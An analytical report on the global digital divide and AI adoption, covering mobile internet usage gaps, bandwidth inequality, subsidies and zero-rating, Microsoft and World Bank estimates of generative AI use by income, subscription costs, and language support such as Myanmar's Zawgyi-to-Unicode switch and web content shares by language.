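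GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry association GSMA, reports that 4.8 billion people were using mobile internet by the end of 2025 and about 3.4 billion were not. About 3.1 billion of those not using it lived in areas with mobile broadband coverage. GSMA counted 160 million new mobile internet users in 2025, down from 190 million the year before.

GSMA's total is 1.3 billion lower than ITU's 6.1 billion people online in 2025, mostly because the two define use differently. GSMA counts people who use mobile internet on their own device, while ITU also counts someone who borrows a relative's phone or uses a computer at school. Both definitions are reasonable, and the gap roughly indicates how many people have some access without a connected phone of their own. The distinction matters for AI because an assistant that remembers its user and holds private conversations is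 poorly suited to a borrowed phone.

Africa has by far the largest usage gap. From 2015 to 2024 its coverage gap fell from 41 to 9 percent of the population, but its usage gap widened by nearly 20 points, to 64 percent, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. The widening is partly a result of network expansion, because when an operator puts up a tower, everyone in range who doesn't go online moves from the coverage gap to the usage gap. Coverage rose by 32 points over the period, while the share of Africans using mobile internet rose by only about 12 points, to 27 percent.

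Most people in the usage gap do not own a phone that can go online. In GSMA's surveys in low- and middle-income countries, the price of a handset is the most common barrier, followed by a lack of digital skills. Others worry about safety, cannot read well, or find little worth reading in their own language. GSMA represents companies that sell connections, and it proposes cheaper chips and lower taxes on phones. Its ranking of the barriers is plausible, but ITU's price data for the least developed countries suggest that what GSMA's members charge is still part of the problem.

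### Bandwidth

The number of people online does not show how good their connections are. Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, has measured the divide by bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second. For each country, he took each kind of subscription, such as landlines, mobile phones and broadband lines, multiplied the number of subscriptions by their speed, and added up the results.

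In the 1980s, counting telephone lines was a reasonable way to compare countries' communication capacity. A line carried one conversation in any country, so a country with twice as many lines had about twice the capacity. With broadband, one household's fiber connection can carry thousands of times as much data as another's basic mobile phone, though each counts as one subscription.

Bandwidth stayed concentrated even as subscriptions spread. In *Technological information inequality as an incessantly moving target* (2014), Hilbert found that the average person in a developed country had about 40 kilobits per second more than the average person in a developing country in 2001, and over 3 megabits per second more in 2010, although poor countries were catching up on phones during that decade. The relative gap opened when broadband arrived and later narrowed, so he thinks each new generation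 of equipment reopens the divide. This supports van Dijk and Hacker's objection that the S-curve fits only a technology that stays the same.

His *The bad news is that the digital access divide is here to stay* (2016) extended the series to 172 countries and the years 1986 to 2014. Throughout, ten countries held 70 to 75 percent of the world's installed bandwidth, but their ranking changed. China overtook the United States in 2011, and by 2014 it had 29 percent of the total while the United States had 13 percent. China's share was about one and a half times its share of the world's population and the United States' was about three times, so a ranking by total bandwidth partly reflects population. China's rise also shows that a middle-income country can close this gap within a couple of decades if it invests enough.

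More recent figures show the same pattern. Multiplying ITU's 2025 numbers for fixed broadband lines per person by the data each line carries gives about 197 gigabytes a month per person in high-income countries and under 2 gigabytes in low-income ones. That is a ratio of more than 100 to one, compared with about four to one for the share of people using the internet that year. The gap in mobile data per subscription is much smaller, at roughly eightfold in the 2025 edition and sixfold in the 2026 edition, though revisions may again account for some of the decrease.

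Whether this matters for AI depends on how people use it. A typed conversation with a chatbot uses less data than most web pages, but sending it photographs or talking to it by video uses much more.

### Subsidies, competition and free access

Governments and companies have tried to spread access faster in several ways, and the best evidence is on school subsidies. The American E-Rate program, which Congress authorized in 1996, pays between 20 and 90 percent of a school's bill for connections, with the largest discounts for schools with many poor pupils. In *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan (2006) estimated the program's effect by using differences in the discounts that similar schools received, with data on every public school in California from 1996 to 2000.

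By 2000, California had about 66 percent more classrooms with internet access than it would have had without the subsidy. Urban schools and schools with many Black and Hispanic pupils responded most. Rural schools responded much less, although the program was partly meant to help them. Goolsbee and Guryan found no clear effect on test scores.

Compaine had a point when he argued that schools made most of their gains before the subsidy arrived. Education Department surveys found internet access in 3 percent of American classrooms in 1994, 51 percent in the fall of 1998, when the first grants were just going out, and 77 percent two years later. The subsidy sped up growth that was already fast, and it had the most effect in places where access was spreading slowly.

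Competition between operators has done much to widen access to phones in poorer countries. Scott Wallsten (2001) compared 30 African and Latin American countries between 1984 and 1997 in *An Econometric Analysis of Telecom Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Africa and Latin America*. Countries where mobile operators competed with the old telephone company had more lines and payphones per person and cheaper local calls. Privatizing the state company did little by itself and helped mainly where a separate regulator oversaw it. Governments that allowed competition may also have been better run in other ways, so competition may not explain all of the difference.

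The third approach was to give people free access to a small part of the internet. In 2014 Facebook launched an app in Zambia, later called Free Basics, that let customers of a partner operator use Facebook and some other sites without paying for data, a practice called zero-rating. Facebook argued that some access was better than none and that a free sample would lead people to the full internet. It said that half of those who tried the app were paying for data within 30 days.

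Critics of Free Basics, particularly in India, objected that Facebook was choosing which sites poor people could see, and that startups outside the app could not compete with a free service. In February 2016 India's telecom regulator banned operators from charging different prices for data depending on the content, because most Indians were not yet online and it thought operators should not shape what new users would see. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days.

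People who tried the app may have been about to buy data anyway, so Facebook's figure does not show that the app brought them online. In 2016 the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition that campaigns for cheaper connections, surveyed some 8,000 mobile internet users in eight countries. Of those who had used a zero-rated service, 88 percent had been online before using one. This is evidence against the claim that free services are the main way people first get online, though the survey covered all zero-rated offers, not just Free Basics.

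Later events in India suggest that the ban did poor people little harm. In September 2016 a new operator, Reliance Jio, entered the market and gave away data for the whole internet for about six months, which the new rule allowed because the offer favored no site. It signed up 100 million customers in under half a year. By the regulator's figures, the average price of a gigabyte fell by more than 90 percent between 2014 and 2018. In 2017 Jio also addressed the cost of handsets by offering a basic internet phone for a refundable deposit of 1,500 rupees, about $23. Few countries could count on a similar entrant. Jio's parent company could afford the losses because it had large profits from oil refining. Several rivals went bankrupt or merged, leaving India with far fewer operators.

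## Income and access to AI

People in rich countries use AI more than people in poor ones, but researchers disagree about how much more. AI companies publish few user numbers by country, so most comparisons rely on one of two estimates. Microsoft bases its estimate on usage data from its own software, while a World Bank study uses visits to websites. The two nearly match for rich countries, but Microsoft's estimate is about four times as high for the rest of the world.

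### Microsoft's estimate

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. It starts with anonymized records from its own software, which runs on many of the world's personal computers but few of its phones, and infers use elsewhere. According to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), it adjusts for each country's mix of operating systems and devices, internet penetration and population. These adjustments matter most in countries where people go online mainly by phone, which are usually poorer. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), some countries' figures are regional averages, and coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

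The table's figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from a summary by the Thai news site RYT9, *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026). The earlier figures come from Microsoft's own report.

| Period | Global North (%) | Global South (%) | Gap in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
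| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 | 2.08 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 | 2.09 |

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) is subtitled "A Widening Digital Divide". The gap in adoption between the Global North and South has widened from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates has hardly changed. Microsoft also stated that adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North as in the South in early 2026, which is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3). Relative to their starting levels, adoption grew by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South. In the next quarter it grew by about 5 percent in both.

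The odds ratio rose slightly, whereas it would have stayed constant if the South were merely late. Had the South followed the North's curve, it would have reached about 17.0 percent by the second quarter of 2026 instead of 16.2. A revision to Microsoft's adjustments could easily erase this small shortfall. The first two rows also cover half-years and the last two cover quarters, so the steps between them may not be comparable. The North had already passed 16.2 percent before the series began, so the South is more than a year behind, but the series is too short to show by how much.

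The North and the South are both so early in adopting AI that six quarters of data cannot show whether the South will reach the same level of adoption later or level off at a lower one.

Two averages for the whole world also hide large differences between countries. The world figure for the second quarter, 18.8 percent, implies that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South. The South includes Thailand, an upper-middle-income country at 13.4 percent, and far poorer countries.

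### Counting visits to ChatGPT

The World Bank study *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) separated the poorest countries from the rest. It uses data from Semrush, a company that estimates website traffic from user panels, tracking codes and server logs. For each income group, the study divides the number of people who visited ChatGPT in a month by the number of internet users, as counted by the ITU.

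| Income group | ChatGPT users per 100 internet users, April 2024 | The same, April 2025 | Monthly visits per ChatGPT user, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17.3 | 24.3 | 8.0 |
| Upper-middle | 4.2 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Lower-middle | 3.9 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Low | 0.26 | 0.68 | 12.4 |

ChatGPT use grew fastest in low-income countries, where the share of internet users who used it rose 2.6 times in a year, and the ratio between high- and low-income countries fell from 66 to 36. In September 2025, OpenAI similarly reported from its own records that ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest. But low-income countries started from almost nothing. Of the roughly 164 million monthly users ChatGPT gained worldwide over the year, nearly 100 million were in high-income countries and only about half a million in low-income ones.

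The gap between high-income and lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India, Nigeria and Bangladesh, is more worrying because it widened. The rate of use in high-income countries was 4.4 times that in lower-middle-income countries in 2024 and 5.2 times in 2025. If lower-middle-income countries had been following the same adoption curve after a delay, the ratio would have fallen. Over that year at least, they were adopting AI more slowly, not just later.

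The last column of the table shows that ChatGPT users in poor countries visited it as often as users in rich countries, and those in the poorest countries visited it more often. This is surprising given the older divides. Liu and colleagues conclude that closing the divide will take more users rather than heavier use by existing ones. However, the finding does not prove that poor countries would use AI as heavily as rich ones once everyone had access.

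The few people who use chatbots in a low-income country are probably students, programmers and office workers, and the next million users may be less interested.

The result is also consistent with Comin and Mestieri's finding that poor countries now receive new technologies quickly but use them less intensively. They measure intensity by a country's total use, which depends on both the number of users and how much each one uses the technology. ChatGPT had almost no adoption lag, because it reached most countries on the day OpenAI released it. But the average internet user in a high-income country made about 23 times as many visits as one in a low-income country. The share of people online is also about four times as large in high-income countries, so the gap in visits per inhabitant is close to a hundredfold. The gap in fixed broadband traffic is about the same.

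### Why the estimates disagree

Microsoft's ratio between rich and poor countries is 1.8, while the ratio in the World Bank study by Liu and colleagues ranges from 4 to 36. Microsoft divides by everyone of working age, and Liu and colleagues divide by internet users only. This makes the discrepancy harder to explain, because counting people who are offline should widen the gap between rich and poor countries, yet Microsoft's gap is narrower.

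The most extreme ratio, 36, comes from treating low-income countries as a separate group. These countries have few internet users, so they barely affect an average for the whole South. Merging the three lower income groups gives a share of about 5 percent of internet users who visited ChatGPT in April 2025, and lowers the ratio to a little under 5, which is still well above 1.8.

The web traffic data and Microsoft's figures show similar levels of use in rich countries but very different levels in poorer ones. In high-income countries, 24 percent of internet users, or about 23 percent of the population, visited ChatGPT, and Microsoft's figure for the North in the same half-year was 22.9 percent. In other countries, the web traffic implies that 3 or 4 percent of people used ChatGPT, while Microsoft's figure for the South was 13.1 percent.

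China accounts for some of the gap between Microsoft's figures and the World Bank study's. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, and people use Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, which Microsoft's definition includes but a count of ChatGPT visitors leaves out. Because China is the largest upper-middle-income country, its absence pulls that group's figure far down. Phones account for another part of the gap, because Semrush records visits from phone browsers but only some activity inside apps, and people in poorer countries depend most on phones. The time periods also differ. Microsoft covers half a year and the World Bank study covers April, so someone who tried a chatbot once in March 2025 is counted only by Microsoft.

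All three would make the web traffic figures too low for poorer countries. Microsoft's method would make the figures for those countries too high, because it extrapolates from people who use personal computers, and in a poor country those people tend to be better educated and better paid than their neighbors. The true ratio between rich and poor countries probably lies between the ratios the two methods give, and nobody has yet done the surveys in poor countries that would narrow the range.

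### How much of the gap is the old divide

Some of the gap in AI use is simply the gap in internet access. Microsoft's report for the first quarter of 2026 gives both, so one can separate them. The share of people who use AI equals the share who are online multiplied by the share of those online who use AI:

- Global North: 90.1 percent online × 30.5 percent of them using AI = 27.5 percent
- Global South: 65.7 percent online × 23.4 percent of them using AI = 15.4 percent

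The ratio between the two blocs is 1.37 for internet access and 1.30 for AI use among people online. Multiplying these gives the overall ratio in AI use, 1.79. On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add, internet access accounts for 54 percent of the difference and use among people online for the other 46 percent.

If the South had the North's level of internet access and its online population kept using AI at the present rate, 21.1 percent of its people would use AI, and the gap with the North would shrink from 12.1 points to 6.4. The actual share would probably be lower, because people who are still offline are poorer and older than those already online and would probably use AI less.

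There is a more serious problem. Microsoft adjusts its figures for internet penetration in the first place, so when it estimates AI use in a country where few people are online, it lowers the estimate for that reason. Dividing the result by internet access partly recovers what Microsoft put in. The calculation shows what Microsoft's figures imply about the role of internet access, but it is not independent evidence of that role. (The two percentages also refer to slightly different populations, since the internet figure covers all ages.)

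The web traffic data offer a rough check, since Semrush's visitor counts do not depend on internet penetration in this way. In 2025, internet access was about 4 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income countries, and ChatGPT use among people online was 36 times as high. On the same logarithmic scale, access accounts for a little over a quarter of the overall gap in ChatGPT use. If Semrush misses many app users in poor countries, the true share is higher. Either way, connecting everyone would leave a large gap in AI use.

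Microsoft blames the remainder on unreliable electricity, poor internet connections and a lack of digital skills. By its figures, 70.1 percent of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2 percent in the South. That difference is large enough to matter, but people with digital skills are also richer, better educated and more likely to have a desk job, so we can't tell from the figures how many people would take up AI if they were taught these skills.

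### What an answer costs

AI spreads over networks and devices that people already have, an advantage that computers and the internet lacked. In 1998, about 16 percent of people in high-income countries were online, 25 times the share in upper-middle-income countries. In April 2025, a slightly larger share of people in high-income countries used ChatGPT, but this was only about five times the share in upper-middle-income countries, even with China counted as having almost no users.

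Serving each additional user costs more for a chatbot company than for a mobile operator. Once the operator has built a tower, an extra call costs it almost nothing. A chatbot company must run its model on expensive chips for every answer, and long answers cost more than short ones. Companies therefore limit free use by making people wait some hours or switching them to a smaller, less capable model.

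Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Prices fell in the way Compaine described for television sets, but many times faster, which is why free plans are now much better than the paid plans of 2023. But companies have spent much of the saving on more demanding models, some of which work through a problem at length before answering, and subscription prices have not fallen with the price of computing. OpenAI has charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, its standard paid plan, since February 2023, and in December 2024 it added a plan at $200 a month.

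A flat price in dollars takes a larger share of a lower income. The table uses the richest country that could fall in each World Bank income group under the 2025 thresholds, so most countries in each group are poorer than it suggests.

| Country | Yearly income per person | Cost of $20 a month as share of income |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of the low-income group | $1,135 | 21% |
| At the top of the lower-middle-income group | $4,495 | 5.3% |
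| At the top of the upper-middle-income group | $13,935 | 1.7% |
| United States | about $84,000 | 0.3% |

The UN-backed target for affordable broadband is 2 percent of income. By that standard, a $20 monthly AI subscription is affordable only in countries with average annual incomes above $12,000 per person, which leaves out most of the world's population. Users also need a data plan, which in the median least developed country already costs three times the target.

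Advertising could pay for free plans, as it paid for the free internet access that Compaine pointed to in 2000. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. But advertisers pay more to reach people with more money to spend. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and about $5.50 in Asia and the Pacific. Facebook can serve an Indian user profitably at that rate because showing someone a page costs very little. An AI answer costs more, and the cost is about the same wherever the user lives, so a free plan that covers its costs in the United States may lose money in India.

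### Discounts and free offers

AI companies have cut prices for poorer countries, most of all in India, which has more internet users than any country except China. In July 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, and the mobile operator Airtel offered all 360 million Airtel customers a free year of Perplexity's paid plan. In August OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a plan with higher limits than the free one, at 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month, compared with 1,999 rupees for ChatGPT Plus. At those prices, Go cost about 2 percent of the average Indian income and Plus about 11 percent.

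At the end of October, Google and Reliance Jio, the operator whose free data brought many Indians online in 2016, offered Jio customers 18 free months of Google's paid AI plan, beginning with those aged 18 to 25. A few days later, OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year to Indians who signed up.

OpenAI said that its number of paying subscribers in India more than doubled in the month after it launched Go, which suggests that price had kept many people from subscribing. The increase is weaker evidence that price had limited use of ChatGPT in general, since these subscribers may well have been using the free version already. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, roughly a tenth of Indians online. It is unclear how much of that use resulted from the offers, because ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide had already doubled, from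 400 million to 800 million, between February and October 2025, before the free year of Go began.

Free AI plans are only partly comparable to Jio's free data. Jio could keep prices low afterwards because a network costs little to use once it is built, whereas the AI companies will still have to pay for computing when their free periods end. The first of these periods were due to end in the second half of 2026. The companies are presumably betting that people will be in the habit of using AI by then, or that their usage and data will be worth the cost. Facebook made a similar bet with Free Basics. India's rule against pricing data by its content, which stopped Free Basics, does not obviously apply here because the companies are discounting the AI plan rather than the data.

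Free Chinese chatbots have also put pressure on prices. DeepSeek charges nothing for its chatbot and publishes open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Microsoft found that people in Africa used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate elsewhere, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Liu and colleagues report that high-income countries accounted for 44 percent of visits to DeepSeek in April 2025, compared with 57 percent of visits to ChatGPT.

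Governments trying to widen access to AI have mostly started with schools, as the United States did for internet access with the E-Rate. Estonia's AI Leap program, run jointly with private companies, set out in September 2025 to give 20,000 upper-secondary students access to chatbots. Estonia is a high-income country where nearly everyone was already online, whereas the countries with the widest gaps are the least able to pay for such a program.

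### Richer and poorer households

Within rich countries, income makes less difference to chatbot use than it made to computer and internet use at a similar stage. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American teenagers in the fall of 2025, 62 percent of those in households with incomes of $75,000 or more used ChatGPT, compared with 52 percent in poorer households. In 2000 the gap in home internet access between families with incomes of $75,000 or more and those under $25,000 was 60 points. The comparison somewhat understates the income gap in AI use, because Pew's lower group includes every household under $75,000 and teenagers of all incomes are keen on chatbots. Still, ten points is a small gap, and teenagers in the poorer households were twice as likely to use Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters.

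ChatGPT use among American adults varies widely with education and age. Pew found in early 2025 that 52 percent of those with a postgraduate degree had used it, compared with 18 percent of those with no more than a high school education. The gap by age was wider: 58 percent of adults under 30 had used it, compared with 10 percent of those 65 and over. Young adults are more likely to use ChatGPT but tend to earn less than their parents, so age partly hides the effect of income.

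The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a large survey of Danish workers to official pay records and found that those who took up ChatGPT were already earning slightly more than comparable workers before its release. Denmark has free education and near-universal internet access, so one would expect income to have a small effect there.

Differences in work are a likelier reason for these gaps than the price of a subscription. Office workers have more tasks that a chatbot can help with, and some have an employer who pays for it, while a cleaner or a warehouse worker may have little use for one during the day. Price probably explains little, since $20 a month is 0.8 percent of income for an American household living on $30,000 a year, less than many such households pay for a phone plan. Compaine found in 2000 that many people without computers were not interested in them,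 and the same may be true of some people without chatbots.

In poor countries the gap between households is probably much wider, because the poorest people have no phone that can go online. If only 14 percent of rural people in low-income countries use the internet, at most 14 percent can use a chatbot, even a free one.

### Where income explains little

Income predicts differences in AI use between rich and poor countries fairly well, but it is much worse at predicting how rich countries rank among themselves. Microsoft noted in January 2026 that the United States led the world in AI infrastructure and frontier models (the most capable at the time) yet had fallen to 24th place in the share of people who use AI. It has since climbed to 21st, with 33.0 percent of people using AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a report on the Chinese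 portal ifeng (凤凰网). France and Spain, both poorer per person, were at 49.6 and 45.1 percent. Hungary ranked ahead of Denmark and Germany in the first quarter.

The United Arab Emirates leads in AI adoption, at 73.3 percent in the second quarter, up from 70.1 percent in the first. One proposed explanation is trust. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* credits early government programs, including a summer camp that has run for seven years, and says that about 67 percent of people in the Emirates trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. But people may also come to trust AI because they use it, and two countries are not enough to tell which comes first.

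Another reason to be somewhat suspicious of the Emirates' figure is that about nine-tenths of the country's residents are foreigners, many of them laborers, drivers and domestic workers who may never use an office computer. If Microsoft made its adjustments as though these people behaved like the country's computer users, the estimate will be too high.

Web traffic data provide a check on Microsoft's rankings. In April 2025, Singapore, Luxembourg and Lithuania had the most ChatGPT visits per internet user, at more than four a month, and the United States, France and Japan were in the middle. Singapore is near the top in both sources, and the United States is in neither. The rankings differ for France, which is in Microsoft's top five, and for Denmark, which has heavy ChatGPT traffic but came only 22nd in Microsoft's table, so a country's exact place in either list means little.

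The history of broadband makes America's middling position less surprising. American companies and universities built much of the early internet, but the United States fell from fourth among OECD countries in broadband subscriptions per person in 2001 to fifteenth in 2007.

AI use has also grown faster in some countries than would be expected from their incomes. By Microsoft's count, twelve of the fifteen economies where it grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 are in Asia. South Korea and Japan, where chatbots had become much better at the local language, were among the top three, but use also rose by 31 percent in Laos and 25 percent in Cambodia, compared with 20 percent in the Global North. Laos and Cambodia started from low levels, which makes high percentages easier to reach.

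## Language on computers and on the web

Someone who can afford a phone and lives within range of a network may still find that the phone does not work in their language. Computers store text as numbers, so the phone needs a character encoding, a table that assigns a number to each letter. It also needs a font, which holds the shape to draw for each number, and a keyboard or some other input method. Japanese typists, for example, type how a word sounds and pick the right characters from a list. Someone also has to translate the menus and error messages, and people need something to read in their language once they are online.

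Translated menus, input methods and spellcheckers tend to become available for a language together or not at all. In *Digital Language Death*, the computational linguist András Kornai (2013) checked what Apple and Microsoft offered for each of the world's languages in 2012 and 2013. Every language with translated Apple menus also had an Apple input method, a Microsoft language pack and a free spellchecker. Among languages with an input method from either company, 68 percent had a spellchecker, compared with 1.1 percent of the rest.

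### Two encodings for Burmese

Before the 1990s, countries and companies drew up their own character encodings, and the same number could stand for a French letter on one machine and a Russian one on another. Unicode, first published in 1991, is a single table meant to cover every script. Its editors added Burmese in 1999 and revised its encoding in 2008.

Burmese is harder to display than English because its signs sit above, below, beside and around one another. One common vowel is written to the left of its consonant but pronounced after it. Unicode gives each letter one number, stores letters in the order they are pronounced, and leaves the device to work out their shapes and positions. In the mid-2000s few devices could do that for Burmese. The makers of the Zawgyi font instead gave each variant shape its own number and stored the signs in the order they appear on screen, so any device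 that could load the font could show Burmese. To make room for the extra shapes, they used numbers that Unicode reserves for Shan, Mon and other minority languages of Myanmar.

Zawgyi spread quickly once the country opened up in 2011 and people began buying smartphones. By 2019 about 90 percent of users had it, according to Inquirer's *Code War*, which also describes the problems it caused. Search often failed because people could type the same word as several different strings of numbers. Speakers of minority languages could not write those languages in Zawgyi at all. Yet nobody gained by switching alone, since a person with a Unicode phone could not read what friends posted. The network externality was the same as the telephone's, but here it favored the worse standard.

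In *Facebook's path from Zawgyi to Unicode* (2019), Facebook employees LaGrow and Pruzan described Myanmar as the only country with a large online population that had not settled on Unicode. Text written in Zawgyi, the other encoding in use, looked garbled in Unicode, and vice versa. The split also made accounts less secure and reports of harmful posts harder to handle. According to The Caravel's *Myanmar Begins Transition to International Font Encoding System* (2019), Facebook acknowledged in late 2018 that people had used its platform in Myanmar to spread hate speech, and its staff found Zawgyi posts harder to monitor.

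The government forced the change to Unicode. Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate from* (2019) reports that all ministries had moved to Unicode by April 2019. The communications ministry told importers to bring in only Unicode phones, according to Coconuts' *Move aside, Zawgyi, Unicode is in town*, and the national switch followed in October. Facebook had already stopped offering Zawgyi menus to new users, and it now built converters that let people read posts in either encoding. Because both encodings use the same numbers, a converter has to estimate which one a text uses by checking which reading produces plausible Burmese.

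The switch from Zawgyi to Unicode cost poorer people the most. The Caravel, citing the *Japan Times*, put the share of older phones that could not handle Unicode at 10 to 15 percent, and their owners had to buy a new phone or lose touch. Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode* reported that nobody had worked out what companies would do with years of old Zawgyi text. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) describes migrant workers from Myanmar in Thailand who struggled to use online translation, partly because they had trouble with Burmese keyboard input and partly because they had few digital skills.

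### What Unicode solved and what it left

Unicode solved the problem of text turning to nonsense when it moves between devices. It also lets one document mix any number of scripts, and lets engineers add a script once instead of once per company. Kornai thought in 2013 that it gave any written language a solid basis for going digital.

A script still has to be added to Unicode's table, however. Two teenagers in Guinea invented the Adlam script in the 1980s to write Fulani, which tens of millions of West Africans speak, but Unicode did not include it until 2016. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, scored 300 living and dead scripts on Unicode coverage, keyboards, translation and other kinds of support, and counted 60 of the 158 living scripts as lacking complete support. The count is rough, and he also gives the number of fully supported scripts as 29, which must use a different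 standard, since 158 minus 60 is 98.

A place in the table does not provide a font, a keyboard, an agreed spelling or a spellchecker. It does not help languages that people only speak, or the 120 or more sign languages. Gary Simons and colleagues built a scale of digital support to track these further steps, and Ethnologue, a catalog of the world's languages, now uses it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) describes its five levels. A "still" language has no sign of digital support. An "emerging" language has some digital content or encoding tools, and an "ascending" one also has some spell checking, translated tools or machine translation. A "vital" language adds some speech processing, and a "thriving" one adds virtual assistants.

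Simons and colleagues applied the scale in 2022 by checking 143 tools, and found full support for only 33 languages, or 0.4 percent, according to *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025). The yearly updates can't show how fast that number is growing. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in 30 languages, notes that the list of tools has grown from edition to edition, so the levels are not directly comparable.

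### What the web is written in

W3Techs, a company that surveys websites, publishes the most widely quoted figures on web content by language. The table compares them with the rough share of the world's population that speaks each language, as a first or second language, based on Ethnologue. The English and German figures come from W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), and the Chinese and Hindi figures are approximate.

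| Language | Share of websites (%) | Share of people who speak it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5 | 19 |
| Spanish | 6.0 | 7 |
| German | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Japanese | about 5 | 1.5 |
| Mandarin Chinese | about 1 | 14 |
| Hindi | under 0.1 | 7 |

Relative to its number of speakers, German has an even larger share of the web than English. Hindi has almost no share, though it has more speakers than German and Japanese combined. English has a higher share among the most popular sites than on the web as a whole, at 58.6 percent of the top 1,000, according to W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by ranking* (2026).

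English was more dominant on the web in the 1990s. In a 2009 study for UNESCO, Daniel Pimienta, Daniel Prado and Álvaro Blanco estimated that the share of web pages in English fell from 75 percent in 1998 to 45 percent in 2007, while the share of internet users who spoke English fell from 60 to 32 percent. They searched for the same set of words in several languages and compared how many pages the search engines returned.

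The trend since then is much less clear. In W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), the share of websites in English rises from 51.2 percent in 2018 to 63.6 percent in 2022, then falls to 49.3 percent in 2025. The German share drops from 5.6 to 2.0 percent between 2018 and 2022 and then returns to 5.6. These swings more likely reflect a change in which sites W3Techs examined than real changes in language use, so the series cannot show whether English is gaining or losing ground.

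Pimienta has become the best-known critic of these counts. He mainly objects that surveys of websites handle multilingual sites badly. For example, an Italian manufacturer with pages in six languages and an English home page can be counted as an English site. He estimates that English accounts for only about a fifth of web content, with Chinese close behind. But his estimates rely partly on how many speakers of each language are online, so they assume some of what a count of content should measure. Search engines were no more reliable. In Quartz's *English is no longer the language of the web*, Blanco estimated that they indexed less than 30 percent of the visible web and favored English pages. He guessed that English made up less than 40 percent.

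The disagreement is partly about what to count. W3Techs gives a one-page site the same weight as a site with a million pages, and it leaves out the apps where Chinese users spend most of their time because they are not websites. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies and publishes billions of web pages, counts pages instead, and a little under half of them are in English. Its software recognizes about 160 languages, so a page in any other language either goes unlabeled or counts toward the wrong one. Counts for the smallest languages can therefore be too high or too low. Correcting for all these problems would still leave Hindi's share of the web far below its share of the world's speakers.

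Wikipedia gives a second measure that does not depend on automatic sampling. It has more than 340 language editions, for about 7,000 living languages. English has around 7 million articles and Hindi fewer than 200,000. Article counts can mislead too. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is one of the largest because a Swedish programmer's software wrote most of its articles. Kornai found the same problem with Volapük, an invented language whose edition ranked 37th by number of articles, most of them machine-made entries giving the coordinates of villages. It fell to 163rd when he counted only articles with at least one substantial paragraph.

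Kornai found that a language almost always needed a Wikipedia edition to be in active use online, but that having one was far from a guarantee. The Cree edition, for example, gathered fewer than 60 articles in six years.

### Did missing content keep people offline?

Little of the web is in Hindi or Hausa, so many speakers may see no point in going online. The Internet Society's *Promoting Content in Africa* (2016) raised this as a possible reason why so many Africans within range of a network did not use it. Quartz's *Promoting local languages will get more Africans connected online* describes a survey of 1,000 people in each of 13 African countries, which found that language and a lack of digital skills were among the main barriers.

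It is hard to test whether a lack of content in their language keeps people offline, because cause runs both ways. People go online when there is something to read, and writers publish when there are readers, so when a language has few users and little content online, either shortage could have come first. Viard and Economides (2015), in *The Effect of Content on Global Internet Adoption*, compared countries using a statistical method they developed to separate the two directions. They found that more content substantially raised adoption, and that the effect was larger in countries with more disparate languages. This supports the idea that language isolation keeps people offline, but a comparison of countries cannot show whether a speaker of a small language went online for content in that language or in the national one.

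Quast (2016), in *Making the Next Billion Demand Access*, found a more direct test in South Africa. In late 2010 Google's South African search page began offering menus in Setswana. A professor at the University of Botswana had translated them for Botswana, where most people speak the language, so the change was not a response to growing demand in South Africa. Quast compared Setswana speakers with everyone else before and after the change, using a national survey of about 10,000 households from 2008, 2010 and 2012.

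In his main estimates, computer ownership rose 2.4 percentage points more among adult Setswana speakers than among other adults, and the share living in a household that had paid for internet access rose 1.2 points more. When he followed the same individuals over time and corrected for the survey's grouping of people into households, the second figure fell to 0.7 points, which was still only just statistically significant.

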